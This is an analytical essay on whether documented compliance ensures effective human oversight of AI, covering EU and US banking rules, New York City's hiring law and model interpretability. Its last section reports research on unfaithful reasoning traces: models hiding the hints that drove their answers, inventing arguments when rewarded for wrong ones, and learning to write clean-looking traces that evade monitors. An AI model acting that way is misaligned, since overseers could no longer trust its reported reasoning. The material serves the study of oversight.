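# Whether formal compliance still guarantees oversight when AI models are harder to interpret, inspect and challenge

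## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Human oversight of an AI system means that people supervise the system and have some way to change what it does. Laws and company policies call for it where AI is used in consequential decisions, such as lending, hiring or medical diagnosis. Organisations usually present documents as evidence of oversight, such as a policy, a list of named reviewers and a log of approvals. These documents can all be in order even if the supervision achieves nothing.

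A hypothetical reviewer at a lender signs off 400 AI-assisted decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The lender promises human review in its policy, and its log shows her name and the time for every decision. Nobody at the lender knows whether she would catch a wrong decision, because nobody has tested this. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, describes a similar reviewer, who may technically reject an output but has several hundred items to clear before the end of the day. It notes that a policy that promises human review may be completely accurate and still leave open who reviews, what they see and whether they can refuse without penalty.

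### Where the claim comes from

In *Scaling AI in banking*, a 2026 comparison of bank supervision in the US and Europe, the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars states a general form of this worry: "Formal compliance alone no longer guarantees effective oversight." The firm argues that control can degrade when models become less interpretable, when outside suppliers limit access, or when the ability to challenge a result is largely theoretical.

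The claim concerns three abilities that the firm thinks banks and their supervisors both need, which are to understand, access and challenge a model. Understanding a model means knowing how it operates, including its logic, its limits and the ways it may fail. Access means being able to reach the model, its data and the infrastructure it runs on, which gets harder when another company owns them. Challenging a model means questioning its outcomes through independent validation, testing and supervisory review.

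US agencies mostly apply their existing rules on model risk, suppliers and consumer protection. The EU adds AI-specific law to several overlapping regimes and relies on documented governance. Forvis Mazars expects difficulty under both approaches. US banks deploy AI faster, and supervision may not keep pace. European banks buy many advanced models from abroad, so what they can inspect depends on their contracts. The firm concedes that most current uses of AI in banking are narrowly limited and does not say that advanced AI has already caused systemic disruption, so the claim is partly a forecast.

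The comparison neither tests the claim nor provides data on it. Forvis Mazars also has services to sell. Its article for US banks, *How Institutions Can Prepare for AI Supervisory Expectations* (2026), lists much the same capacities and ends by offering tailored services. The claim may still be correct, but the evidence for it has to come from other sources.

A little evidence comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which held workshops with 13 banks in 2025 on credit scoring and fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), published in the ECB's supervision newsletter, described a strong increase in AI uses among European banks between 2023 and 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, about half of the 13 banks had introduced dedicated AI policies or committees,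 but the ECB still saw an accountability gap. This fits the claim, but the sample is small, and a gap is to be expected while the committees are new.

### Compliance, oversight and the people who do it

Formal compliance means an organisation meets a rule's stated requirements and can show it with documents, assigned roles and completed steps. Effective oversight means people can notice when an AI system is wrong and change what happens as a result. The lender above complies, but nobody knows whether its oversight is effective.

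Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. A reviewer who corrects ten wrong decisions but changes twelve equally important right ones to wrong ones fails this standard, even though she noticed errors and acted on them.

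Two kinds of organisation matter throughout. The provider builds or sells the AI system, and the deployer uses it. An overseer is anyone whose job includes checking the system, and the job takes different forms:

- A front-line reviewer looks at single outputs, usually before they take effect.
- A validator works for the deployer and tests the model as a whole, ideally without having had a hand in building or choosing it.
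- An outside auditor or a public supervisor, such as a banking authority, examines the organisation and its evidence.

The person affected by a decision has no such job, but she may know something the file lacks, for instance that the debt on her record belongs to someone else. Contestation is her attempt to have the decision explained, reviewed and corrected. It can expose errors that every official overseer missed.

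Gaube and colleagues sort oversight into similar layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight that enforces rules and contracts. Problems missed at one layer can be caught at another. For example, a radiologist may miss the system's misreading of one scan, but a colleague who tracks monthly error rates would notice the pattern. Adding people can also weaken oversight. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

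*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that having to sign off on a decision does not make someone an overseer. It separates two positions that people often lump together as "human in the loop". A gate is a person without whose action the process yields no decision, while a switch is a person who can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs by itself. Oversight in the paper's sense requires a switch, systematic preparation and a real capacity to reduce risk. The lender's reviewer is a gate. She could also be an overseer, since one person may hold both positions, but her 400 daily approvals are not evidence that she is. Baum and Laux warn that holding both positions invites conflicts of interest and weakens critical distance. When this is unavoidable, they suggest putting an independent overseer at another layer.

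### The vocabulary of understanding, access and challenge

Interpretability is how far a person can work out why a model produces the outputs it does. An explanation is a statement someone receives about why the model produced a particular output, and it is faithful if it matches what determined that output. Transparency is how much the provider or deployer discloses about the system, its data and its use.

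A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A provider can publish every parameter of a large model, and still nobody may understand how it works. A lender can keep a simple ten-line scorecard secret. A rejected applicant can receive a clear explanation that has nothing to do with the real cause of the rejection. Authors also use the terms differently. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use "interpretability" for presenting inputs and outputs in a form that suits human readers, and "system understandability" for making the system's processes clear. A vendor that advertises an interpretable product may therefore mean only that its dashboard is readable.

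Many language models write text while working towards an answer, which provides another source of information. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning trace and actions. A reader cannot assume that a trace is faithful, even though it reads like an explanation.

Overseers can have different levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its internal activity.

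Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed or stopped. At the front line, the main threat to challenge is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The simplest figure that organisations collect is the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers reject or change. This rate is hard to interpret alone, because a rate of one per cent could mean that reviewers are not paying attention or that the system is right 99 times in 100. A tester can distinguish between these explanations by placing a known mistake, called a seeded error, among real cases, because the tester knows the right answer.

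### How the record and the reality come apart

An inspector can enforce a rule only if it specifies something the inspector can check. Whether wrong decisions get caught is hard to check, so the rule or the standard beneath it specifies a proxy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) illustrates this with the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers can remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system. In a checklist version, the inspector checks whether the overseer "has been made aware" of that tendency. One training session permanently satisfies this item, even though the overseer's awareness may last only a week.

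The same step appears in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which pairs the law's oversight requirement with verification methods that include documented oversight mechanisms and audit trails. Checking for such items is useful, since if there is no way to stop the system, no experiment is needed to show that the overseer cannot stop it. A checklist can therefore give strong evidence that oversight is bad, but only weak evidence that it is good.

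Langer and colleagues compare the checklist with direct testing, in which overseers work with the system for a set time and researchers count the errors they detect and correct. Direct testing measures the goal itself, but it is expensive, needs people trained in experiments, and its results may not carry over to another workplace or to the next version of the system. For some goals, especially fairness, there is no agreed right answer to test against. An organisation may prefer the checklist only because it cannot afford direct testing.

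A stand-in's link to the goal can weaken without any change in the record. Suppose the lender's reviewer handled 50 cases a day when the policy was new, and the provider has since replaced the model with one she has never studied. Her log is longer but otherwise looks the same. Good performance can also weaken the link, so each signature may be weaker evidence of careful review as the system improves. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. They add that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness.

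Auditors have long distinguished between a control's design (would it meet its aim if people carried it out as described?), its implementation (is it in place?) and its operating effectiveness (did it work in practice over a period?). AICPA (2019), the standards of the US accountants' professional body, define an audit of a company's financial reporting controls as covering both design and operating effectiveness. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the board that oversees US company auditors, also covers tests of operating effectiveness. At the lender, the design is sound if the reviewer is supposed to see the full file and have time to read it. Implementation is sound if she is in the job and her screen has a working reject button. Judging operating effectiveness requires evidence from her actual work.

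The evidence an auditor needs depends on how the lender has worded the control's aim. If the aim is that a person reviews each decision, 400 signatures a day are strong evidence that the lender meets it. If the aim is that wrong decisions do not reach customers, the signatures are no evidence, and an auditor would need to know how many wrong decisions came in and how many the reviewer stopped. An auditor can report good operating effectiveness on the first, easier aim without testing the second.

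In an older sociological account, the gap serves a purpose rather than arising by accident. Meyer and Rowan's *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977) argues that organisations such as schools and hospitals survive partly by having the structures that outsiders expect, whatever those structures achieve. Inspecting results closely would only expose inefficiency publicly, so these organisations keep the formal structure but loosen its tie to daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Hospitals, for example, count patients treated instead of patients cured. Inspection becomes ceremonial, data on results disappear from view, and people inside and outside the organisation carry on in confidence and good faith, overlooking discrepancies.

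Meyer and Rowan argue from examples and do not measure how common decoupling is, but they do give a reason to expect it in human review of AI. Decoupling should be weakest where customers can easily judge the product, and good review is very hard to judge because the mistakes it catches never reach anyone. Their account also suggests a way to distinguish decoupling from drift. If the link has merely drifted, managers should have little reason to refuse a test with seeded errors. Organisations that have decoupled tend not to have figures showing whether review works, and proposals to collect them tend to stall.

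The words "no longer" in the Forvis Mazars claim are therefore doubtful. Auditors and sociologists were describing the gap between formal compliance and effective oversight decades before banks had language models, so compliance cannot have guaranteed effective oversight in the past either. The Mondaq commentary makes the more defensible claim that the problem is old and that AI makes the gaps easier to hide because it is faster and less transparent.

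### What an overseer needs

If signatures are poor evidence, an assessor needs to know what to look for instead. Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her objections by default. She has epistemic access if she knows enough about her situation to see a risk and to know which action would reduce it, though she does not need perfect knowledge. She has self-control if she can decide on an action and follow through, which she may be unable to do after hours of dull, uneventful monitoring. She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates has a conflict if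 she must also correct unfairness by inviting people the system ranked lower.

The researchers argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. If so, an organisation that appoints an overseer but gives her no time and no power to refuse cannot fairly blame her for the error she missed.

Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into things an assessor can examine. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and overseers detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that the action is feasible at that moment without unacceptable drawbacks. The table shows both schemes alongside the lender's reviewer and the Forvis Mazars capacities.

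| Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Closest match in Gaube and colleagues | What to ask about the reviewer | Forvis Mazars capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Information is available, detected and interpreted | Does she see the applicant's file, or only a score? | Understand, access |
| Causal power | Authority to act; a feasible intervention | Does the loan decision change when she rejects the output? | Challenge |
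| Self-control | Attention, as part of detection | Is she still reading at item 300? | None |
| Fitting intentions | Willingness to act | Does she miss her daily target if she disagrees? | None |

The empty cells are a weakness in the Forvis Mazars list. A bank could understand its model thoroughly, have full access to it and give every reviewer the right to challenge it, and oversight could still fail because the reviewers are tired or earn bonuses for speed. Sterz and colleagues note that even a small administrative rule that looks like accountability on paper can weaken oversight, because people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding.

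Both schemes rest on reasoning and on earlier research about people and automation, and neither is an experimental result. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. An assessor can use the conditions to find what is missing, but not to decide whether the oversight is sufficient.

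### Splitting the claim into parts that evidence can settle

The Forvis Mazars claim combines several statements, each of which could be true or false independently. One is that models are becoming less interpretable. Testing this means comparing what a competent person with current tools can work out about the models organisations use now and the ones they used before. Greater complexity alone does not show that models are less interpretable, because the tools for studying them may also improve.

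Another claim is that access to models is narrowing. Evidence on this comes from contracts, technical interfaces and what providers actually hand over. A deployer can lose access even if no provider tightens its terms, by replacing a model it built with one it rents.

Showing that challenge has become empty requires evidence of results at each place where challenge should happen: whether reviewers caught errors, whether validators got models changed or stopped, and whether affected people got decisions reversed. A right that nobody has used may be empty, or it may be unused because little went wrong. Only a test or a close look at individual cases can distinguish the two.

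The claim holds only where an organisation can satisfy the rules while its oversight fails. Even if models are more opaque, access is narrower and challenge is weaker, compliance would remain a good guide if the rules required evidence that exposed these losses, because an organisation that lost control would also fall out of compliance. One well-documented case of compliance without effective oversight is enough to refute a guarantee. Showing that AI has made such cases more common requires a comparison with older systems under similar rules, which is much harder to find.

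## What the rules require and what paperwork alone can satisfy

The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to requiring proof that oversight works, but its oversight duties do not apply yet. US bank supervisors have described good human review in some detail, but those descriptions are not binding.

### The duties in Articles 14 and 26

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so of the two uses in the ECB's workshops, only credit scoring would fall under these duties.

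The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

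The detail is in paragraph 4. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies. The lender's reviewer might need to know that the model does badly on self-employed applicants, and to notice if it starts rejecting many more of them.
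- (b) Stay aware of automation bias. A reviewer can know all about this tendency and still give in to it.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available. A score of 0.7 might be a probability of repayment or a probability of default, and a reviewer who mixes them up will approve the wrong people.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
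- (e) Intervene while the system is running, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The first three items roughly match what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two match causal power. Like the Forvis Mazars capacities, the list leaves out reviewer fatigue and targets that discourage disagreement.

An extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can easily check that two people signed, but it is much harder to find out whether the second person looked at the faces or just relied on the first person's signature.

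According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, so anyone who thinks 72 seconds is too short for a loan decision would have to argue that the lender's reviewer lacks the necessary support.

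### When the duties start and who will define them

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, legislators separated from a larger package and fast-tracked to beat that date. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

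- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 111 of the Act exempts most systems put on the market before the relevant date from the high-risk rules, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that buys its credit model in 2027 and does not change it could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years.

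A lender that advertises "Article 14 compliance" in 2026 is describing its preparations, because the duty does not yet apply. There are therefore no enforcement decisions against which to test the Forvis Mazars claim in Europe, and the argument has to rest on the wording of the Act and on experience with other rules.

The wording leaves a lot open, but guidelines and technical standards should clarify it. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on how the high-risk requirements work in practice. The Commission has also asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for technical standards, and one of their drafts covers logging, transparency and human oversight together. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the postponement partly because the standards were late.

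The standard may matter more in practice than Article 14 itself. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. If the standard calls for a documented override procedure, having one will usually be enough, but if it calls for trials in which reviewers face known errors, providers will have to run them. Without a standard, each provider has to work out for itself what "effectively" means.

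### US bank guidance and the OCC framework

In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk that made effective challenge a central idea in the field. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes principles for developing, validating, monitoring and governing models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

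The new guidance is a weak standard for AI oversight. The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce outputs) because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit model but not a language model that summarises the applicant's payslips for the reviewer. The agencies also state that the guidance is not enforceable and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI.

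Quartz (2026) reported in June that US regulators were already asking about AI in routine examinations, particularly whether AI tools use data they have no permission to use. So a bank can face questions about its AI even where no text sets out the right answers.

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), and a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for what US law calls artificial intelligence, and the framework covers ordinary uses such as lending, payments and customer service. It mainly addresses generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out.

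The framework has sixteen components and an illustrative scheme of four risk tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the OCC's examples:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, hard to reverse, high impact, partly or fully autonomous | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions, releasing fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, with a person monitoring | AI-assisted underwriting, handling money-laundering alerts |
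| 3, moderate | Supports a decision, with mandatory human review; reversible | Summarising documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | No direct action and no customer or financial data | General staff questions, internal productivity tools |

A system's tier depends more on the consequences of failure and how much people control it than on its technical sophistication. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

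Under this design, human review can move a system from tier 1 to tier 2. The lender's model looks like AI-assisted underwriting, which is tier 2. But if the reviewer approves whatever appears on her screen, the model is effectively making the credit decisions, and tier 1 would fit better. Crowell & Moring advise that banks may need to show evidence of the human oversight their risk assessments rely on. Otherwise, ineffective review could still qualify a system for tier 2's lighter controls.

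The OCC seems well aware of the problem. In its framework, it warns against reducing human roles to "a nominal click", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. A reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and capacity, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. A second National Law Review article on the framework adds that high-volume approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene, may undermine oversight. The lender's reviewer is in almost exactly this situation. On substance, the framework comes closer than Article 14 to defining effective oversight because it deals with workload.

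The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Most of its sentences about banks use "may" or "could".

An examiner who finds a nominal click also has limited ways to respond. The usual formal tool is a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank must fix something. Under a standard that took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the framework came out, the OCC can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring note that a practice can meet those criteria before any loss occurs. Even so, careless review of small consumer loans could harm applicants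 without putting much of the bank's money at risk.

Other laws still apply to what the AI does. If a bank's chatbot misstates a fee, the bank may have broken consumer protection law even if it has a record that someone approved the chatbot. These laws apply to the result, so paperwork about oversight cannot satisfy them. They work best when the customer notices the error, but a person whom a model wrongly refuses a loan may never find out.

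The advocacy group Better Markets argues that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). This somewhat overstates the framework's neglect of reasons. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the tiering factors include explainability, including whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for the notice it must send a rejected applicant. But the scoring scheme is optional, so this factor gives applicants no protection of their own.

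The OCC's document is itself an example of the problem it describes. In a footnote, the agency discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. That is probably true, but readers can't tell from the footnote how careful the review was.

Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. Accountability gives managers a reason to care whether human review works, but they would still need evidence of whether it does.

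The ECB's supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028, published in November 2025, include banks' AI strategies, governance and risk management, with a focus on generative AI. They don't set a minimum standard for human review. Enforcing the AI Act at banks falls mainly to national financial supervisors, who pass relevant findings on to the ECB.

### What the usual documents leave open

The table pairs each of six duties from these texts with the document an organisation would probably offer as proof. The pairings are illustrative, since neither the Act nor the OCC prescribes these documents.

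| Duty | Likely document | Fact it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies, Article 14(4)(a) | Instructions for use, training certificate | Would she recognise a wrong output among 400 ordinary ones? |
| Remain aware of automation bias, Article 14(4)(b) | Signed attendance list from a training session | Does she follow the system less often when it is wrong? |
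| Interpret the output correctly, Article 14(4)(c) | User manual, screenshot of the explanation panel | Does she draw the right conclusion from what she sees? |
| Override or stop the system, Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Written procedure, screenshot of the reject button | Does the customer's outcome change when she presses it? |
| Competence, training, authority and support, Article 26(2) | Job description, appointment letter | How long does she have per case, and what happens to her if she disagrees often? |
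| Human review that is more than a nominal click, OCC framework | Log of approvals and interventions | How many wrong decisions did she approve? |

A timestamped log is more useful than a training certificate because it can expose bad oversight by itself. If the lender's reviewer approved 60 loans in one minute, the log is enough to show the problem without an experiment. The certificate reveals little, since it would look the same however she performed afterwards. An assessor who has time for only one document should therefore ask for the timestamped log.

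The override row is also easier to settle than the others. An assessor can have the reviewer reject an output in a test case, then follow the file to see whether the applicant still receives the original decision. This takes an afternoon and needs no statistics. The question in the last row is much harder to settle and would require a test with deliberately planted errors.

### New York City's hiring law

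New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI rules for which outsiders have tried to measure compliance. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use an automated tool to help choose candidates to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. It does not require human oversight, but the public documents it requires should make compliance easy to check.

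In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices.

Wright and colleagues explain that the numbers cannot show whether nearly all employers were breaking the law. An employer must publish an audit only if its tool is in scope, and the employer largely decides that for itself. Under the city's rules, a tool is in scope if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A missing audit might mean that the employer broke the law, that it uses no such tool, or that it uses one and has concluded that the law does not apply. The researchers call this state "null compliance".

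Under the scope rule, an employer has nothing to publish if it maintains that a recruiter makes the decision and that the score is one factor among several. If the recruiter simply invites whoever the tool ranks highest, that claim is false, but outsiders can't see that. A nominal human reviewer can therefore exempt a hiring tool from the law entirely, whereas under the OCC's scheme such a reviewer might only get a bank a lighter tier.

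Even the published audits are hard to interpret. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. The ratio compares how often a tool selects one group with how often it selects the most-selected group. The tools may have been mostly fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that their tools were out of scope. Wright and colleagues raise employer discretion as a possible explanation.

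The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, audited the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The department also relied heavily on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about these tools to 311, the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

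The auditors' 17 cases are potential violations, so they do not prove that half the companies broke the law. But the supervisor found only one case when it checked the same companies under the same rule. A clean report therefore depends heavily on how the supervisor checks, even when the law requires only that certain documents exist.

### The objection that hollow oversight is already illegal

A lawyer could object that the Forvis Mazars claim misrepresents what compliance requires. Article 14 calls for systems that people can *effectively* oversee, and policies on paper are not enough to meet that requirement. If the lender's reviewer cannot catch errors, the lender or its provider has failed to comply, even if nobody has noticed yet. On this view, compliance still guarantees oversight, and Europe needs better enforcement.

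Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer could not defend itself by producing an appointment letter for an overseer who had no time to do the job. The Act also requires more than documents from providers. Under Article 9, they must test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, to ensure that the systems meet the requirements of the same section of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight.

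The objection depends on a stricter reading than the wording supports. Providers must build systems that people *can* effectively oversee and supply them so that overseers *are enabled* to do the five things in paragraph 4. Deployers must choose suitable people and support them. Suppose the provider builds a clear interface and the lender appoints a trained reviewer with a reasonable caseload. Both have a good argument that they have met their obligations, even if the reviewer approves most of the wrong decisions because the system is usually right and she has stopped looking closely. Courts may eventually read the Act more strictly, but they have not yet had a case in which to do so.

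The larger difficulty is that someone has to check whether oversight is effective. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems without an outside body. Deployers have no matching duty to test their reviewers. Article 27 requires some deployers, including lenders that score individuals' credit, to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, but for human oversight, the assessment only has to describe the measures. National authorities can investigate and inspect, though New York's experience suggests that much depends on how actively they use these powers.

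The timing of the checks is also poor. The provider tests the system before selling it, so the tests don't account for the lender's reviewers, their caseload or their bonus scheme. A trial with ten attentive volunteers is weak evidence of how one employee will perform in her eighth month on the job. Later checks will probably come mostly after a complaint or a serious incident, so an authority would examine the oversight after it had failed someone.

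The Act sets no detection rate or error threshold for human overseers, so the provider chooses how to measure their performance. One provider might ask trial users to find the stop button and report that all succeeded. Another might place 50 wrong outputs among 1,000 and report that users caught 31. Both could write in their technical documentation that they had tested human oversight, but only the second would have learned whether people notice errors. The second test costs more, so a provider has a reason to prefer the first unless a standard rules it out.

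The objection is even weaker in the US, because neither the April guidance nor the OCC framework requires effective human review of generative AI. A bank whose review is only a formality therefore does not violate either text. It may violate a consumer or lending law if the AI's errors produce unlawful results, but someone would have to find those results.

European law requires more than paperwork, but formal compliance still does not guarantee oversight. A bank can show its board or supervisor only formal compliance. As long as the AI provider chooses the test and nobody tests the bank's reviewers, a file from a bank with good oversight can look the same as a file from a bank with none.

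Once the duties apply, an assessor can act on this objection by asking a provider which metric and threshold it set for human oversight under Article 9, and what the result was. A provider that cannot answer may have a legal problem even if its file is complete.

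## Whether AI models are becoming harder to interpret

The Forvis Mazars claim is based on the premise that models are becoming less interpretable. This could mean that the models are more complex, that the tools for studying them are worse, or that developers disclose less about them. In each case the lender's reviewer would see less of how the system works, but the three problems need different responses. For example, a better research tool helps with a complex model only if the supplier lets the reviewer use it.

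### Why a trained network is hard to read

A simple credit scorecard is readable because a person wrote each line for a reason. It might deduct 20 points for a missed payment and add 15 for five years in the same job, and a reviewer can redo the sum by hand.

A language model also does arithmetic, but nobody chose its weights, the numbers it calculates with. The model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which combines them using its weights. It then produces a probability for every possible next word. During training, a program compares these predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a huge number of repetitions, the model has billions of weights that work well together but have no labels showing what each one does.

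Researchers usually find that a single unit inside a network responds to several unrelated concepts, and that a concept such as missed payments or self-employment is spread over many units. This makes the network harder to interpret than if each unit stood for one concept. A likely reason for the overlap is that networks have to represent far more concepts than they have units.

Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, like three spokes of a wheel set 120 degrees apart. Each concept then produces a distinct pair of values, but neither unit represents a single concept, so a person who inspects the units one at a time learns very little. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the values cancel out to zero, as they would if none were present. A network can still work despite such collisions because most concepts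 are absent from most texts.

A lender that replaces its scorecard with a language model therefore immediately gets a less interpretable system. Whether language models themselves are becoming harder to interpret is a separate question, which depends on whether the indirect methods of interpreting them still work. Their growing size is poor evidence that they are, because a network of ten billion weights was already too large to read by hand, and growing to a trillion makes no difference in that respect.

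### The reasoning trace as a partial window

The easiest indirect way to interpret a model is to read its reasoning trace. A typical language model sends each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of a calculation it can do before it has to write something. Each word it writes becomes input for the next pass, so the trace works like scratch paper that an overseer can read.

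*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains when monitoring a model's written reasoning should work. The position paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It distinguishes necessity from propensity. Some tasks are too long for a model to complete without writing steps down, so its reasoning has to appear in the text. On easier tasks a model may write its reasoning out, but only because training happened to leave it with that tendency. Necessity gives an overseer firmer assurance, since further training can remove a propensity.

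The paper calls the opportunity fragile. One danger is that if a developer penalises traces that look bad, the model may learn to write traces that look good without changing its behaviour. Avoiding this pressure would mean giving up some useful training methods that work on the trace directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps. This method may turn out to be the right approach to safety even if it makes traces less informative.

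Another danger is that developers will build models that do more of their reasoning internally, as numbers, before they write anything. Providers can also withhold the written reasoning, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it released its first reasoning model, o1, and showed users only a summary. A summary can leave out the real cause of an output even when the full text includes it.

People rarely read traces in bulk. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one model review another's actions and reasoning text. What people can learn from the traces therefore also depends on the reviewing model.

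### Experiments with planted hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's reasoning trace reports what changed its answer. They gave two models test questions with hints about the answers, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice, since a faithful trace should then mention it. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, the hint appeared on average in 25 per cent of the traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent of those from DeepSeek R1.

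In a loan file, the hint might be a note that a manager dislikes the applicant's employer. If the note changes the model's recommendation but the trace discusses only income and debts, a reviewer could read the whole trace without learning that the note affected the result.

The Anthropic team also rewarded models for picking wrong answers that matched the hints. The traces often left out the shortcut and contained made-up arguments for the wrong answer. This is worse than an omission because a reviewer who finds a plausible argument may stop looking.

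These results do not show a decline over time, and an earlier comparison suggests an improvement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a similar test on reasoning models and ordinary ones. DeepSeek R1 described the influence of the cue 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for the corresponding model without reasoning training. By this measure, language models became easier to interpret when reasoning models arrived. R1's scores of 39 and 59 per cent probably differ because the tests used different cues, so neither is a general rate of faithfulness.

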